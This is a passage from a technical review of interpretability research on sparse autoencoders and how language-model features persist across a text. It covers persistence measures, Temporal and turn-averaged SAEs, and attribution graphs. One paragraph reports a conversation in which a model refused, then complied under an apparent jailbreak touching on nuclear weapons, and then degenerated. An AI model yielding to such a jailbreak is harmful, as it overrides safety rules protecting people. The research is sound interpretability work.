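In both models, D rises steadily along the text, but it stays nearly constant when the positions within each text are shuffled. *Priors in Time* interprets the rise as a sign that later vectors need more concepts to describe them, whereas standard SAEs are built on the assumption that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position. The paper also proves a consequence of this mismatch. If an SAE reconstructs the vectors well but may use no more latents than there are directions in which they vary locally, it must give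 some nearly identical vectors different sets of active latents. A lasting signal could then look broken up in the SAE's output.

D compares vectors from different texts, so its rise shows that these vectors become less alike as the texts go on. It doesn't quite establish that each vector contains more. Suppose that every vector contained exactly one feature, that most texts shared the same few features near the start, and that each text later had a feature of its own. D would rise even though no vector had become denser. We'd expect the vectors to become less alike if the model accumulates context, but also if openings resemble one another more than later passages do.

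### A persistence measure for single features

A correlation between whole vectors adds up the contributions of all features, so two texts can have the same correlation because of entirely different ones. Luo and colleagues therefore measured features one at a time. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents and about 20 active per token. For each latent j they calculated p_j(t), the projection of the vector at position t onto the latent's decoder direction. The persistence of the latent at lag τ is:

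R_j(τ) = ( E[ p_j(t+τ) | j active at t ] − E[ p_j ] ) / ( E[ p_j(t) | j active at t ] − E[ p_j ] )

E stands for an average. E[ p_j ] is the average projection over all tokens, and the other two averages include only cases where the latent was active at t. The denominator is how far the projection rises above its usual level when the latent is active, and the numerator is how much of that rise is left τ tokens later.

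Suppose a latent's projection averages 0.5 over all tokens and 4.5 on the tokens where it is active. Twenty tokens after an activation, the average is 1.5. Then:

R_j(20) = (1.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.25

A quarter of the rise remains. At R = 1 all of it would remain, and at R = 0 the projection would be back at its usual level. The formula doesn't require the latent to be active at t+τ, so a signal below the SAE's threshold still counts.

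Because R is an average, quite different behaviour can produce the same value. The projection may average 1.5 because it faded to 1.5 every time, or because it is back at 4.5 in a quarter of the cases, where the latent has just become active again, and at 0.5 in the rest. The first pattern looks like a standing representation and the second like a feature that comes and goes. Telling them apart would require the whole distribution of projections.

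Luo and colleagues measured R at lags from 1 to 512 tokens in documents of up to 1,024 tokens. They kept only latents that activated at least 256 times, with at least 64 of those activations early enough in a document to measure at each lag, so the results leave out rare features. In both models and for both kinds of SAE, median persistence is high at a lag of one token, falls as the lag grows, and is still clearly above zero at 512 tokens.

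They compared these documents with a shuffled control, made by joining sentences from different documents so that no two neighbouring sentences came from the same source. Each sentence is still coherent, but the text has no overall topic. In the control, persistence falls to about zero well before 512 tokens. They also fitted a power law, in which R is proportional to τ^(−β). The exponent β is about 0.32 for natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the control, so each time the lag doubles, a feature keeps about 80% of its remaining signal in a natural document and about 54% in a shuffled one.

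### Do past activations help to reconstruct later vectors?

Luo and colleagues also tested persistence in a way that starts from the SAE's mistakes. If a feature was active a few tokens ago and the SAE now misses a faint remainder of it, adding some of the old activation back should improve the reconstruction. With f(t−τ) for the activations τ tokens earlier, the corrected reconstruction is:

x̂_ctx(t) = x̂(t) + W_dec ( w_τ ⊙ f(t−τ) )

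The symbol ⊙ means that each past activation is multiplied by its own weight, so it can only contribute along its own decoder direction. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each lag on 200 documents, then measured how much of the SAE's squared error the correction removed on 100 other documents.

| Model | SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at longer lags |
|---|---|---|---|
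| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% at lag 32 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% at lag 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at lag 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at lag 16 |

When they instead fitted the weights to activations from the shuffled documents, keeping the vectors to reconstruct the same, the correction made the reconstruction very slightly worse. The gain therefore depends on activations from the right document, not just on having extra weights to fit. At lag 1, between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, depending on the model and the SAE, so most features tend to continue in the same direction. The average weight was 0.07 to 0.09, so a latent with a value of 10 at the previous token would add less than 1 to the reconstruction at the current one.

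These effects are small. Gemma's BatchTopK SAE misses about 27% of the variance in the vectors, and 0.4% of that is roughly 0.1% of the total. But the test can only detect what the SAE has missed. If a persistent signal is strong enough for the SAE to detect it again at the current token, there is nothing left to correct, and the test counts the feature as contributing nothing. The correction also uses only one lag at a time. The result is best read as confirming that the SAE misses some faint signal, and it doesn't measure how much context the vectors contain.

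### Smoothness

A different statistic measures how abruptly a latent's activation changes from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced it to evaluate SAEs that they had trained to keep a chosen group of latents, the high-level ones, similar across neighbouring tokens. For one text, it is:

Δ = average over j of max over t of | f_j(t) − f_j(t−1) | / ‖ x(t) − x(t−1) ‖

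The average covers every latent that is active at least once in the text. For each one, the formula takes the largest jump between consecutive tokens, relative to the change in the model's own vector at that step, so a latent isn't penalised for jumping where the vector also jumps. The final score is the average of Δ over many texts, and a lower score means smoother latents.

In Gemma 2 2B, the high-level latents scored 0.10, the other latents in the same SAE 0.15, and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE 0.13. In Pythia-160M, the corresponding scores were 0.09, 0.17 and 0.13.

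Smoothness is a poor measure of duration, although it is used to measure consistency over time. If a latent jumps from 0 to 3 at one token and back to 0 at the next, while the model's vector changes by 20 at each step, its largest relative jump is 3/20, or 0.15. A latent that jumps to 3 and stays there for 200 tokens gets the same 0.15. Weak latents also score better than strong ones with the same pattern, because their jumps are smaller.

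Averaging a latent's activation over past tokens also lowers the score, whatever the model is doing. In persistent SAEs, each latent keeps a running average of its own activations. Luo and colleagues scored the slowest 1% of these latents in Gemma and got 0.034 for the running averages and 0.263 for the activations before averaging, which are less smooth than those in an ordinary SAE. R is more useful for studying how a model keeps track of context, because it uses the model's own vectors and takes the lag into account.

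### Persistent text or persistent memory

None of these statistics is enough by itself to show whether the model has any memory of earlier tokens, because texts stay on the same topic for a long time. An article about cells will mention proteins, membranes and enzymes from beginning to end. Consider a model with no memory, which computes its biology feature from the current word alone. Suppose the feature is active, at a projection of 4.5, on a quarter of the words in biology articles, and that the projection is 0.5 on all other words. If biology articles are rare, the average over all tokens is also about 0.5. Twenty tokens after any activation, the chance that the current word is a biology word is again about a quarter, so the average projection is 1.5 and R is 0.25. R would still be 0.25 at a lag of 500 if the article were still on the same topic.

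The shuffled control only partly deals with this problem. Because it uses the same model, the same SAE and sentences from the same collection, it does rule out that the long persistence in natural documents is an artefact of the formula or comes only from grammar within sentences. But splicing unrelated sentences together removes both the earlier sentences on the topic, which a model with memory could have remembered, and the later words on the topic, from which a model without memory could have computed the feature again. The observed fall in persistence is therefore consistent with both explanations.

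A simple form of memory would predict the opposite. If a sentence about enzymes is followed by one about tax law, and the model holds on to the topic regardless, the biology feature should stay raised throughout the sentence about tax. A signal that survives a change of subject is therefore better evidence of memory than the slow decay in natural documents. The curves for the shuffled control don't isolate such a signal, because short lags mix pairs of tokens from the same sentence with pairs from different ones. The drop to about zero at longer lags is evidence against memory that persists regardless of subject, but not against a model that keeps a topic while it is useful and drops it once the text has moved on.

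The context-correction test also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Its control swaps in activations from an unrelated text, which would be useless for reconstruction under either one.

Some informal evidence suggests that signals can survive a change of subject. Bhalla and colleagues joined four texts end to end (a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question) and plotted the eight most active latents of one of their SAEs. Most changed sharply from text to text, but some stayed active in later, unrelated parts. The SAE computes its latents from the current vector alone, so whatever kept these latents active must have been in the model's vector at that point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain past context. This is only one example, though, and a latent with a broad meaning, such as "academic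 writing", might well respond to more than one of the texts even if the model retained nothing from the earlier ones.

### Why translated texts share more features when they are longer

A check that Anthropic published in September 2025 comes closer to separating the two explanations, although it had another purpose. Its researchers were comparing the features active in a text with those active in its translation. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. For example, if each text has 300 active features and they share 100, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. The researchers noticed that overlap rises with text length and considered two explanations.

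One explanation is that the rise comes from activations unrelated to meaning. Features sometimes activate weakly because the model is uncertain or the dictionary is imperfect, and others track position, which any two texts share. These activations could come to dominate the score. The other explanation is that the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, and this representation becomes increasingly similar in the two languages.

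To decide between them, the researchers measured the overlap between English paragraphs and their French translations, comparing the first sentences with the last. Sentences don't get longer towards the end of a paragraph on average, so if length alone were responsible, the two overlaps should be similar. The last sentences usually overlapped more. They then repeated the comparison with unrelated English and French paragraphs, where a fuller representation of the content should reduce the overlap. In these, the last sentences overlapped less than the first.

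Anthropic concluded that the model probably has a richer understanding later in the context, and described the work as preliminary. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs makes this conclusion much stronger, because features for position in the text could have raised the overlap between the last sentences of a paragraph and its translation, but would have done the same for unrelated paragraphs. The result also agrees with the growing dimension that *Priors in Time* measured, since in both cases the representations of different texts move apart as the texts go on.

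This is better evidence of memory than a slow decay in R. A model that computed its features only from each sentence's own words would have about as much information in the first sentence as in the last, so the extra overlap presumably comes from the sentences in between. But the first and last sentences may also differ in other ways. Opening sentences may be vaguer or harder to translate closely, in which case the overlap would rise even if the earlier text contributed nothing.

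### Keeping the words fixed

Keeping the current words the same and changing only what came before them closes this gap. Neuroscientists had used this design to study how the brain follows a story, and Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, applied it to LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and "and". They ran the network on the second part once after its real first part and again after 30 passages from elsewhere in the novel. Since the input is identical from the "and" onwards, any difference in a unit's activation must come from the earlier words and can't be a product of repetitive text.

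Chien and colleagues tracked how fast this difference shrank in each unit as the network read the shared words, and defined the unit's timescale as the time the difference took to halve. About 70% of the 635 units they could measure had timescales below three words and only about 13% had timescales above seven, a split that an average over all units would hide. In some of that 13%, the difference was still large after more than 20 words.

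What ended the earlier passage mattered as well. When it ended in a full stop instead of the comma, most units showed little effect of the earlier words. If transformers do anything similar, a control made of separate sentences gives them a cue to let go of the context at every join, and the fast decay in the shuffled documents would underestimate how long a signal can last within a continuous passage. (Whether they do is an open question here, since an LSTM has much more reason to clear its single state.)

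Skrill and Norman-Haignere developed a related procedure for large language models in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*. They swap words in the input to estimate a model's integration window, the stretch of text over which one word influences the response. Like the LSTM experiment, this measures the influence of earlier words directly rather than inferring it from the similarity of neighbouring vectors.

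Even a perfect version of this experiment would reveal less about a transformer than about an LSTM. If an LSTM unit still reflects the earlier passage at the twentieth shared word, the network's state must have carried the information through the previous nineteen, whereas a transformer could have attended directly to the passage. Testing whether a transformer holds the context throughout would require checking for the same dependence at the words in between, including those where predicting the next word doesn't require that context.

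## Sparse autoencoders trained to prefer features shared across a passage

A standard SAE learns from one token at a time, and researchers find out only after training whether any of its latents stay active across tokens. With two newer methods, researchers decide before training that some latents should describe a stretch of text. Training a Temporal SAE pushes a chosen group of latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. A turn-averaged SAE learns from the average of all the vectors in a message. The methods reflect different expectations about where in a text a model represents what the text is about.

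### The Temporal SAE's assumptions about language

Bhalla and colleagues developed the Temporal SAE because they found the latents of ordinary SAEs too local. They list more than fifty latents for the word "the" in one public dictionary. They attribute this to SAE training, which treats tokens as unrelated, and think a lack of deeper structure in language models is a less likely explanation.

Their method assumes that each new word a person produces depends on the text so far and on two sets of hidden variables. The high-level variables h(t) include the topic and the speaker's intent, and the low-level variables l(t) include details such as the grammatical gender of the word at t. In a sentence about how plants turn sunlight into energy, the topic is plant biology throughout, while "plural noun" applies only to words like "plants". Bhalla and colleagues assume that the high-level variables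 are about the same at any two tokens of a text, h(t) ≈ h(t′). They also assume that the high-level variables alone are enough to approximately reconstruct the model's vector, and that the low-level variables supply the rest.

To connect this picture to the transformer, the method also assumes that the vector x(t) determines both sets of variables exactly. Every vector must then contain a full description of the subject, even at a word like "by". This is the standing representation account. Because the method assumes it, the results can support it only where they could have been different.

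### Two reconstruction losses and a contrastive loss

Bhalla and colleagues use a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, of which about 20 are active per token. They assign the first 20% to a high-level group and the other 80% to a low-level group. With z(t) for the activations of the high-level latents, W_H for their decoder directions and f(t) for all activations, the reconstruction losses are:

L_H = ‖ x(t) − ( W_H z(t) + b_dec ) ‖²

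L_all = ‖ x(t) − ( W_dec f(t) + b_dec ) ‖²

Minimising L_H trains the high-level latents to reconstruct the vector as well as they can on their own, and minimising L_all trains the low-level latents to fill in what is missing. Together these losses give a two-level Matryoshka SAE, but neither loss favours latents that stay active across tokens.

That preference comes from the contrastive loss. Training loads each token's vector together with its predecessor's and shuffles these pairs, so a batch of N pairs comes from many different texts. Let z_i be the high-level activations at the later token of pair i, z′_i those at the earlier token, and s the cosine similarity:

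L_contr = − (1/N) Σ_i log [ exp s(z_i, z′_i) / Σ_j exp s(z_i, z′_j) ] − (1/N) Σ_j log [ exp s(z_j, z′_j) / Σ_i exp s(z_i, z′_j) ]

In the first sum, the numerator measures how similar token i is to its predecessor. The denominator adds up token i's similarity to the earlier tokens of all N pairs, nearly all of which come from other texts. The fraction is large only if a token is more similar to its own predecessor than to the other earlier tokens. The second sum makes the same comparison starting from the earlier tokens. The full loss is L_H + L_all + α L_contr, with α = 1.

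The mismatched tokens in the denominators are the negative pairs. Without them, the easiest way to make neighbouring tokens similar would be to give every token in every text the same high-level activations. A plain penalty on the difference, ‖z_i − z′_i‖², would then be zero, although those activations would carry no information about the text.

A batch might contain one pair from an article on enzymes and one from an article on tax. If each token has a similarity of 0.8 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other one, the fraction is e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.1), or about 0.67, and its negative logarithm is 0.40. If all activations are identical, the fraction drops to 1/2 and its negative logarithm rises to 0.69, so constant latents score worse than informative ones.

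The danger that latents would become constant seems to have been smaller in practice than in theory. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the plain penalty in Pythia-160M, probes that used five latents became 7 percentage points less accurate at predicting a text's subject and 10 points less accurate at predicting its source. With constant latents, the probes would have lost nearly all their accuracy. Presumably the reconstruction loss already prevented collapse, because constant latents can't reconstruct vectors that vary.

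The negative pairs also influence which lasting features the SAE learns. If nearly every text in a batch is in English, a latent for English is active in both matched and mismatched pairs, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The loss favours features that distinguish one passage from the others. A Temporal SAE is therefore unreliable for finding persistent features that most texts share.

### What probes can read from the two groups

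Bhalla and colleagues tested what the latents contain using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They computed the latents at each of the last 20 tokens of a question and trained probes to predict the question's subject category, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Each probe could use 1, 5, 10, 20 or all of the latents.

In both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, probes on the Temporal SAE identified the subject and the source question much more accurately than probes on BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs. They identified part of speech about as accurately as the other probes. The pattern was the same for Wikipedia articles and a collection of web pages.

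The result for the source question is the least surprising, because the contrastive loss trains the high-level latents to be similar for tokens from the same text and different for tokens from different texts. The subject result is more informative, since the training used no subject labels. Both results are relevant to how the model keeps track of context. If the latents at a word like "of" identify the question, attention must have brought information from the rest of the question to that word. But the accuracy is measured over all 20 tokens, so it could come mostly from distinctive nouns.

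The high-level and low-level latents are less distinct than their names suggest. When the groups were tested separately, the high-level latents were better for identifying subject and source, but both groups were equally good for identifying part of speech. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the high-level latents were again smoother than the low-level ones in Gemma but less smooth in Pythia (0.18 against 0.11). The two groups did not clearly differ in how long their signal lasted.

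Bhalla and colleagues also tried other settings on Pythia. When they paired each token with a random recent token instead of the one just before it, accuracy on the source question rose by 11 points and accuracy on part of speech fell by 10. Making the high-level group half of the dictionary had a similar effect. In both cases, accuracy on the subject changed by only 2 points. So the settings researchers choose partly determine how much an SAE reveals about the passage and how much about the individual word.

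The extra loss slightly reduces how well the SAE reconstructs the model's vectors. In Pythia, the Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance in those vectors, compared with 95% for both the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. In Gemma, it explained 75%, compared with 75% for Matryoshka and 76% for BatchTopK. Luo and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap in Gemma, with 70% for the Temporal SAE compared with 72% and 73% for the other two. Training also needs more memory, because each token has to be paired with the one before it.

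### Texts spliced together

Bhalla and colleagues used a Temporal SAE in their example of four texts spliced together, where some latents stayed active after the subject changed. Some latents also rose and fell with each answer option in the biology question, so even latents trained to be smooth follow the structure of a text. On the same four texts, the strongest latents of ordinary SAEs were much noisier or stayed active throughout.

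Latents that become active in one text and stay active in the next could show that traces of the old subject exist, but not that such traces are typical. The contrastive loss trains the encoder to use anything in the current vector that helps match it to the previous one. If the vectors contain faint traces of earlier text, those traces help with the matching, and the encoder may learn to amplify them. A simple check would be to run the model on the later texts alone and see whether the same latents are still active.

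Steering gives some evidence that the high-level latents affect what the model writes. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with 30 features, raising one latent at a time, and had Llama 3.3 70B grade whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE combined the two better than the other SAEs they tried. With a latent for medical case reports set very high, the model still wrote about a patient with a history of smoking, while the nearest latent in a Matryoshka SAE made it repeat digits. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering usually adds a feature along the whole text, which is normal for a latent trained to be active throughout. That explains why steering works well with these latents, but it doesn't show that the model itself maintains the signal at every token.

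### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, don't compare neighbouring tokens at all. They average the model's vectors over one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an ordinary SAE on the result. For a turn T with |T| tokens:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ x(t), over all t in T

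L = ‖ x̄ − dec( enc( x̄ ) ) ‖²

Here enc is the SAE's encoder and dec is its decoder. The average has as many dimensions as a single vector, so the SAE needs no other change. The practical motive for averaging is to give researchers fewer activations to look through. With 128 active latents per token, a 1,000-token message produces 128,000 activations, while the turn-averaged SAE produces about 128 for the whole message.

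Averaging removes most of the detail about individual words. In a turn of 200 tokens, a feature for the word "bank" that reaches a strength of 4 at one token contributes 4/200, or 0.02, to the average. A feature for finance with a strength of 1 at every token contributes 1. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly changing part of a signal and removes the rest.

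A feature with a strength of 4 at 50 scattered tokens and 0 at the other 150 has the same average as a feature with a strength of 1 at all 200. Turn-averaged latents can show what a message is about, but not whether the model represents the subject throughout the message or only at the tokens where that representation is needed.

The average also weights every token equally, although transformers may not spread information evenly across tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the vector at a full stop can contain a summary of the preceding sentence. If a 200-token turn has ten full stops, information present only at those tokens enters the average at a twentieth of its strength. Der and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

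### Decoupled and nested versions

Since averaging discards detail, Der and colleagues tried two ways of learning about the turn and its tokens together. The decoupled version splits each vector into the average for the turn and the deviation from it, x(t) = x̄ + ( x(t) − x̄ ), and trains a separate SAE on each part:

L_turn = ‖ dec_1( enc_1( x̄ ) ) − x̄ ‖²

L_token = ‖ dec_2( enc_2( x(t) − x̄ ) ) − ( x(t) − x̄ ) ‖²

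The sum of the two reconstructions approximates x(t). The drawback is that researchers can't measure how a turn-level feature affects token-level ones by removing it. The removal shifts every vector in the turn and their average by the same amount, so the token-level SAE's input, x(t) − x̄, doesn't change.

The nested version uses one SAE and reserves an inner group of h latents for the average:

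L = Σ_t ‖ dec( enc( x(t) ) ) − x(t) ‖² + α ‖ dec_h( enc_h( x̄ ) ) − x̄ ‖²

The subscript h means that only the inner latents are used. The full dictionary has to reconstruct individual tokens, while the inner latents alone have to reconstruct the turn's average. Der and colleagues tried values of α from 0.25 to 4 and settled on 1. The structure resembles the Temporal SAE's, but the inner latents don't have to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens.

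They trained all versions on layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the assistant's messages from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, of which about 128 were active at a time. They measured the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared length of the original, so a perfect reconstruction scores 0 and an SAE that always returns zero scores 1.

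| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half of the latents inner | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, a quarter of the latents inner | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The ordinary per-token SAE has an error of 0.355 on turn averages, more than three times that of the SAE trained on them. Der and colleagues attribute this to an average being unlike any single vector in the per-token SAE's training data. The higher error doesn't mean that per-token latents fail to capture what the turn is about. One could instead encode the tokens separately and average the reconstructions, and errors that point in different directions would partly cancel. But this would use far more than 128 latents, which Der and colleagues wanted to avoid.

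The nested SAE comes close to the specialised SAEs on both measures, so the same set of directions can describe both averages and single tokens reasonably well. We'd expect this if the turn-level features are also present in the individual vectors, but the result doesn't show how many positions contain them.

### How well the latents describe a message

In one of the conversations, a chatbot claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, when the answer is 88. One of the turn-averaged latents active on this message is labelled as incorrect answers to puzzles about excluding digits. The per-token SAE had latents for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the mistake. However, the label may be too specific. The other examples that strongly activate this latent are also wrong answers to such puzzles, so a latent that responds to the puzzle, whether or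 not the answer is right, would get the same label. Testing the latent on correct answers would show whether it responds only to mistakes.

Der and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so they also ran a larger comparison on 2,000 messages. Claude summarized each message in 24 entries covering its subject, tone, certainty and so on, without quoting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then saw two lists of latent descriptions and judged which list covered the summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. It won 79.7% against the per-token latents with the highest single activations.

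A matching test gave the opposite ranking. The judge had to pick which of ten messages matched a list of descriptions. It chose correctly 95.0% of the time when the list described the per-token latents with the highest single activations, and 73.9% of the time when it described the turn-averaged latents. Averaging removes rare words, which identify a message better than its tone or subject does.

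The coverage result depends on several choices. Claude labeled turn-averaged latents from whole messages, and per-token latents from messages with the active tokens marked. Labeling from whole messages naturally produces descriptions that sound like summaries. The judge's preference also depended on the format of its answer. When Der and colleagues supplied the first words of the answer, Sonnet's preference vanished, and the turn-averaged latents won 49.1% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 preferred them in both formats, 82.7% of the time with the supplied words and 62.7% without.

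Turn-averaged latents also did slightly better in a comparison that used no judge. Der and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to measure how similar the descriptions were to the summary entries. The similarity was 0.663 for turn-averaged latents and 0.647 for per-token latents ranked by their summed activations. There is thus fairly good evidence that turn-averaged latents describe messages more completely, but how much more is uncertain.

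### Attribution graphs with one column per turn

An attribution graph normally has a node for each active feature at each token and layer, so it soon becomes too large to read. For a 250-token conversation with 10 turns and 128 features active at each of four layers, the graph would have 128,000 nodes. Using one set of features per turn instead of per token reduces this to about 5,000.

Der and colleagues trained new SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 and estimated the effect of a feature A in one turn on a feature B in the same or a later turn, at a higher layer. The weight of the connection is:

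W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) Σ a(t) · ( d_A · g(t) ), over all t in A's turn

Here a(t) is A's activation at token t, and d_A is its decoder direction, scaled to length one. The gradient g(t) measures how B's input, averaged over B's turn, responds to small changes in the vector at t. The product d_A · g(t) therefore estimates how much that average would change if the vector at t moved one unit in A's direction. For a turn-averaged feature, a(t) is the same at every token.

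One test used a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) with twelve paragraphs, each containing a different rule, and eight questions that each called for one of the rules. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" called for the rule to show every step of a calculation. That paragraph's share of the influence on the answer was 0.8 percentage points higher than its 6.2% share for a neutral question. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Per-token latents, combined by turn, did just as well, so this test is better evidence for turn-level graphs in general than for turn-averaged SAEs.

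A second case was a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Starting from the nonsense, Der and colleagues traced the strongest connections back to a feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety rules), and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The graph built from per-token latents led instead to latents for chemical names and the data format JSON. The turn-averaged explanation is easier to understand, but that isn't evidence that it is correct. They assembled the final diagram for this one conversation by hand from about 1,300 nodes.

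To test the connections, they added a vector of length one along A's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in B. They did this for the 40 strongest connections between layers in each of 300 conversations, with each of three types of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The predicted direction of the change was almost always right. The predicted size was less accurate for turn-averaged features than for per-token or nested ones. It was also less accurate in longer conversations, where effects that the linear estimate leaves out can accumulate more.

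They also measured how much of the model's computation passes through the features in a graph rather than through the nodes for what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Nested features accounted for the largest share and turn-averaged features for the smallest, although turn-averaged graphs are easier to read.

The unit of analysis matters more than these scores for understanding how the model keeps track of context. A strong connection from turn 3 to turn 9 suggests that something in turn 3 influenced turn 9, but it doesn't show whether attention retrieved the information directly or the positions in between carried copies. The intervention also changes every token in the turn at once, so it can't show which tokens mattered.

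### Smooth or scattered

Bhalla and colleagues expect a feature for the subject of a passage to stay active from one token to the next. Der and colleagues observe that concept latents in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions instead, and give this as a reason for averaging over the whole turn.

Both could be right, because the observation is about latents and the expectation is about what the model represents. A faint signal for the subject may run through the whole passage but exceed the SAE's threshold at only a few tokens. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an SAE that learns how long each latent should last. Its slowest latents receive new activations disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, which are scattered through a text. But that SAE can fill the gaps with its own running averages, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model's vectors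 contain the signal between those tokens.

If the scattered pattern is real and the signal is absent between activations, a feature for female reference in the earlier passage about Marie would be active only at "Marie", "she" and "her". In the Temporal SAE's high-level group, each isolated activation would make the token less similar to its neighbours, so the contrastive loss would push the feature out of that group. The low-level group could still learn it, because its features don't have to agree between neighbouring tokens. But a researcher who looked for meaning only in the high-level group would miss it.

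If features are smooth instead, the turn-averaged SAE will usually find them, but it won't show where they begin and end. A message that discusses enzymes in its first half and tax in its second has the same average as one that alternates between them. A subject that takes up 20 tokens of a 500-token message enters the average at 4% of its strength. Averaging is therefore safer for finding features when nobody knows which pattern holds, but worse for following context along a text.

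Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared the two approaches on the same billion tokens, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. One of their SAEs, Mean-Chunk, is trained on the average vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, much like the turn-averaged SAE. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and had a language model judge whether each represented a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. The model judged that 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents did, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. The comparison is a little unfair to the Temporal SAE, because only a fifth of its latents are meant to be high-level.

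They also looked for latents that detect backtracking, where someone gives up a plan and tries another. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, more reliably overall than the other methods. When the passages were rewritten without cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the Temporal and BatchTopK SAEs each detected under 5%. This suggests that the Temporal SAE's latent depended on particular words, despite its training for smoothness. But the test was hard for the token-level SAEs by design, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated them.

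Neither approach was better at everything. When Wang and colleagues checked how often scientific papers with the most similar latents came from the same field, the figure was 67.8% for the Temporal SAE and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Their version of the Temporal SAE has a sharper contrastive loss than the original and puts less weight on reconstruction by the high-level group.

Another of their SAEs, Cross-Chunk, is trained to predict the average vector of a neighbouring passage from the same document. Given one passage, it ranked the correct neighbour among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, even though the two passages had few words in common. The Temporal SAE did so 64.1% of the time.

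Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network on the same task to measure how predictable a neighbouring passage is, and it explained about 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average vector. They had run the language model on each passage separately, so neither passage's vectors could contain information carried over from the other. The similarity must come from the passages themselves, which share a subject, a style and often a format. As with the persistence statistics, then, the shared features that an SAE is trained to prefer can come from persistent text as well as from the model's memory of earlier text.

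## Sparse autoencoders that use earlier positions to explain the current one

A Temporal SAE uses neighbouring tokens only during training. Afterwards it computes its latents from one vector at a time, like an ordinary SAE. Two other methods use earlier positions every time they encode a vector. *Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analysis, which explains part of each vector using the vectors before it. Luo and colleagues developed Persistent SAEs, which carry over some of each latent's earlier activation. Both methods make lasting context easier to see, but they also give the autoencoder a memory of its own, so context in its latents may no longer be in the language model's vectors.

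### What a standard SAE assumes about time

The argument for such methods starts from the loss that a standard SAE minimises. With R for a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and c for its weight, the loss is:

L = Σ ‖ x(t) − x̂(t) ‖² + c Σ R( f(t) ), over all positions t

A penalty of this kind is equivalent to a prior, an assumption about which latents are likely before any data come in. The lower the penalty, the more likely the latents. Exponentiating the negative penalty gives the prior itself, and this turns the sum over positions into a product:

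P( f(1), …, f(T) ) ∝ Π exp( −c R( f(t) ) ), over all positions t

Probabilities multiply like this when events are independent, as with coin tosses. The first proposition in *Priors in Time* is therefore that training a standard SAE amounts to assuming that the latents active at one position don't depend on those active at another, and that they follow the same distribution at every position. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of using a penalty, but the paper rewrites the limit as a penalty and gets the same result.

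A latent for French adds the same sparsity penalty whether it is active on forty tokens in a row or on forty tokens scattered over several texts. The penalty for an active latent is also the same at position 5 and position 500, so training in effect builds in the assumption that vectors need about as many latents early in a text as late.

The long runs that Sun and colleagues found show that data can override the prior, so the latents need not be independent. The proposition shows only that training doesn't reward continuity, not that the SAE loses it.

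The second proposition covers the case where the limit on active latents is too tight. Suppose the vectors around some point vary in three independent directions, which represent formality, technical detail and confidence, but the SAE may use only two latents per token. Any fixed pair of latents can reproduce only vectors on a flat plane, and most nearby vectors lie off it. To keep the error low, the SAE has to use different pairs for different vectors. Two nearly identical vectors on either side of a boundary between pairs then get different latents.

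The proof shows that switching happens somewhere, but not how often. Over a small enough region, leaving out the third direction causes so little error that the SAE doesn't need to switch. The proposition also includes the case of exactly as many latents as directions, but the proof doesn't cover it. The result applies even less directly to long texts, because the dimension that rises along a text counts the directions in which vectors from different texts vary, whereas the proposition is about vectors close to a single point.

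### Splitting each vector into a predicted part and a new part

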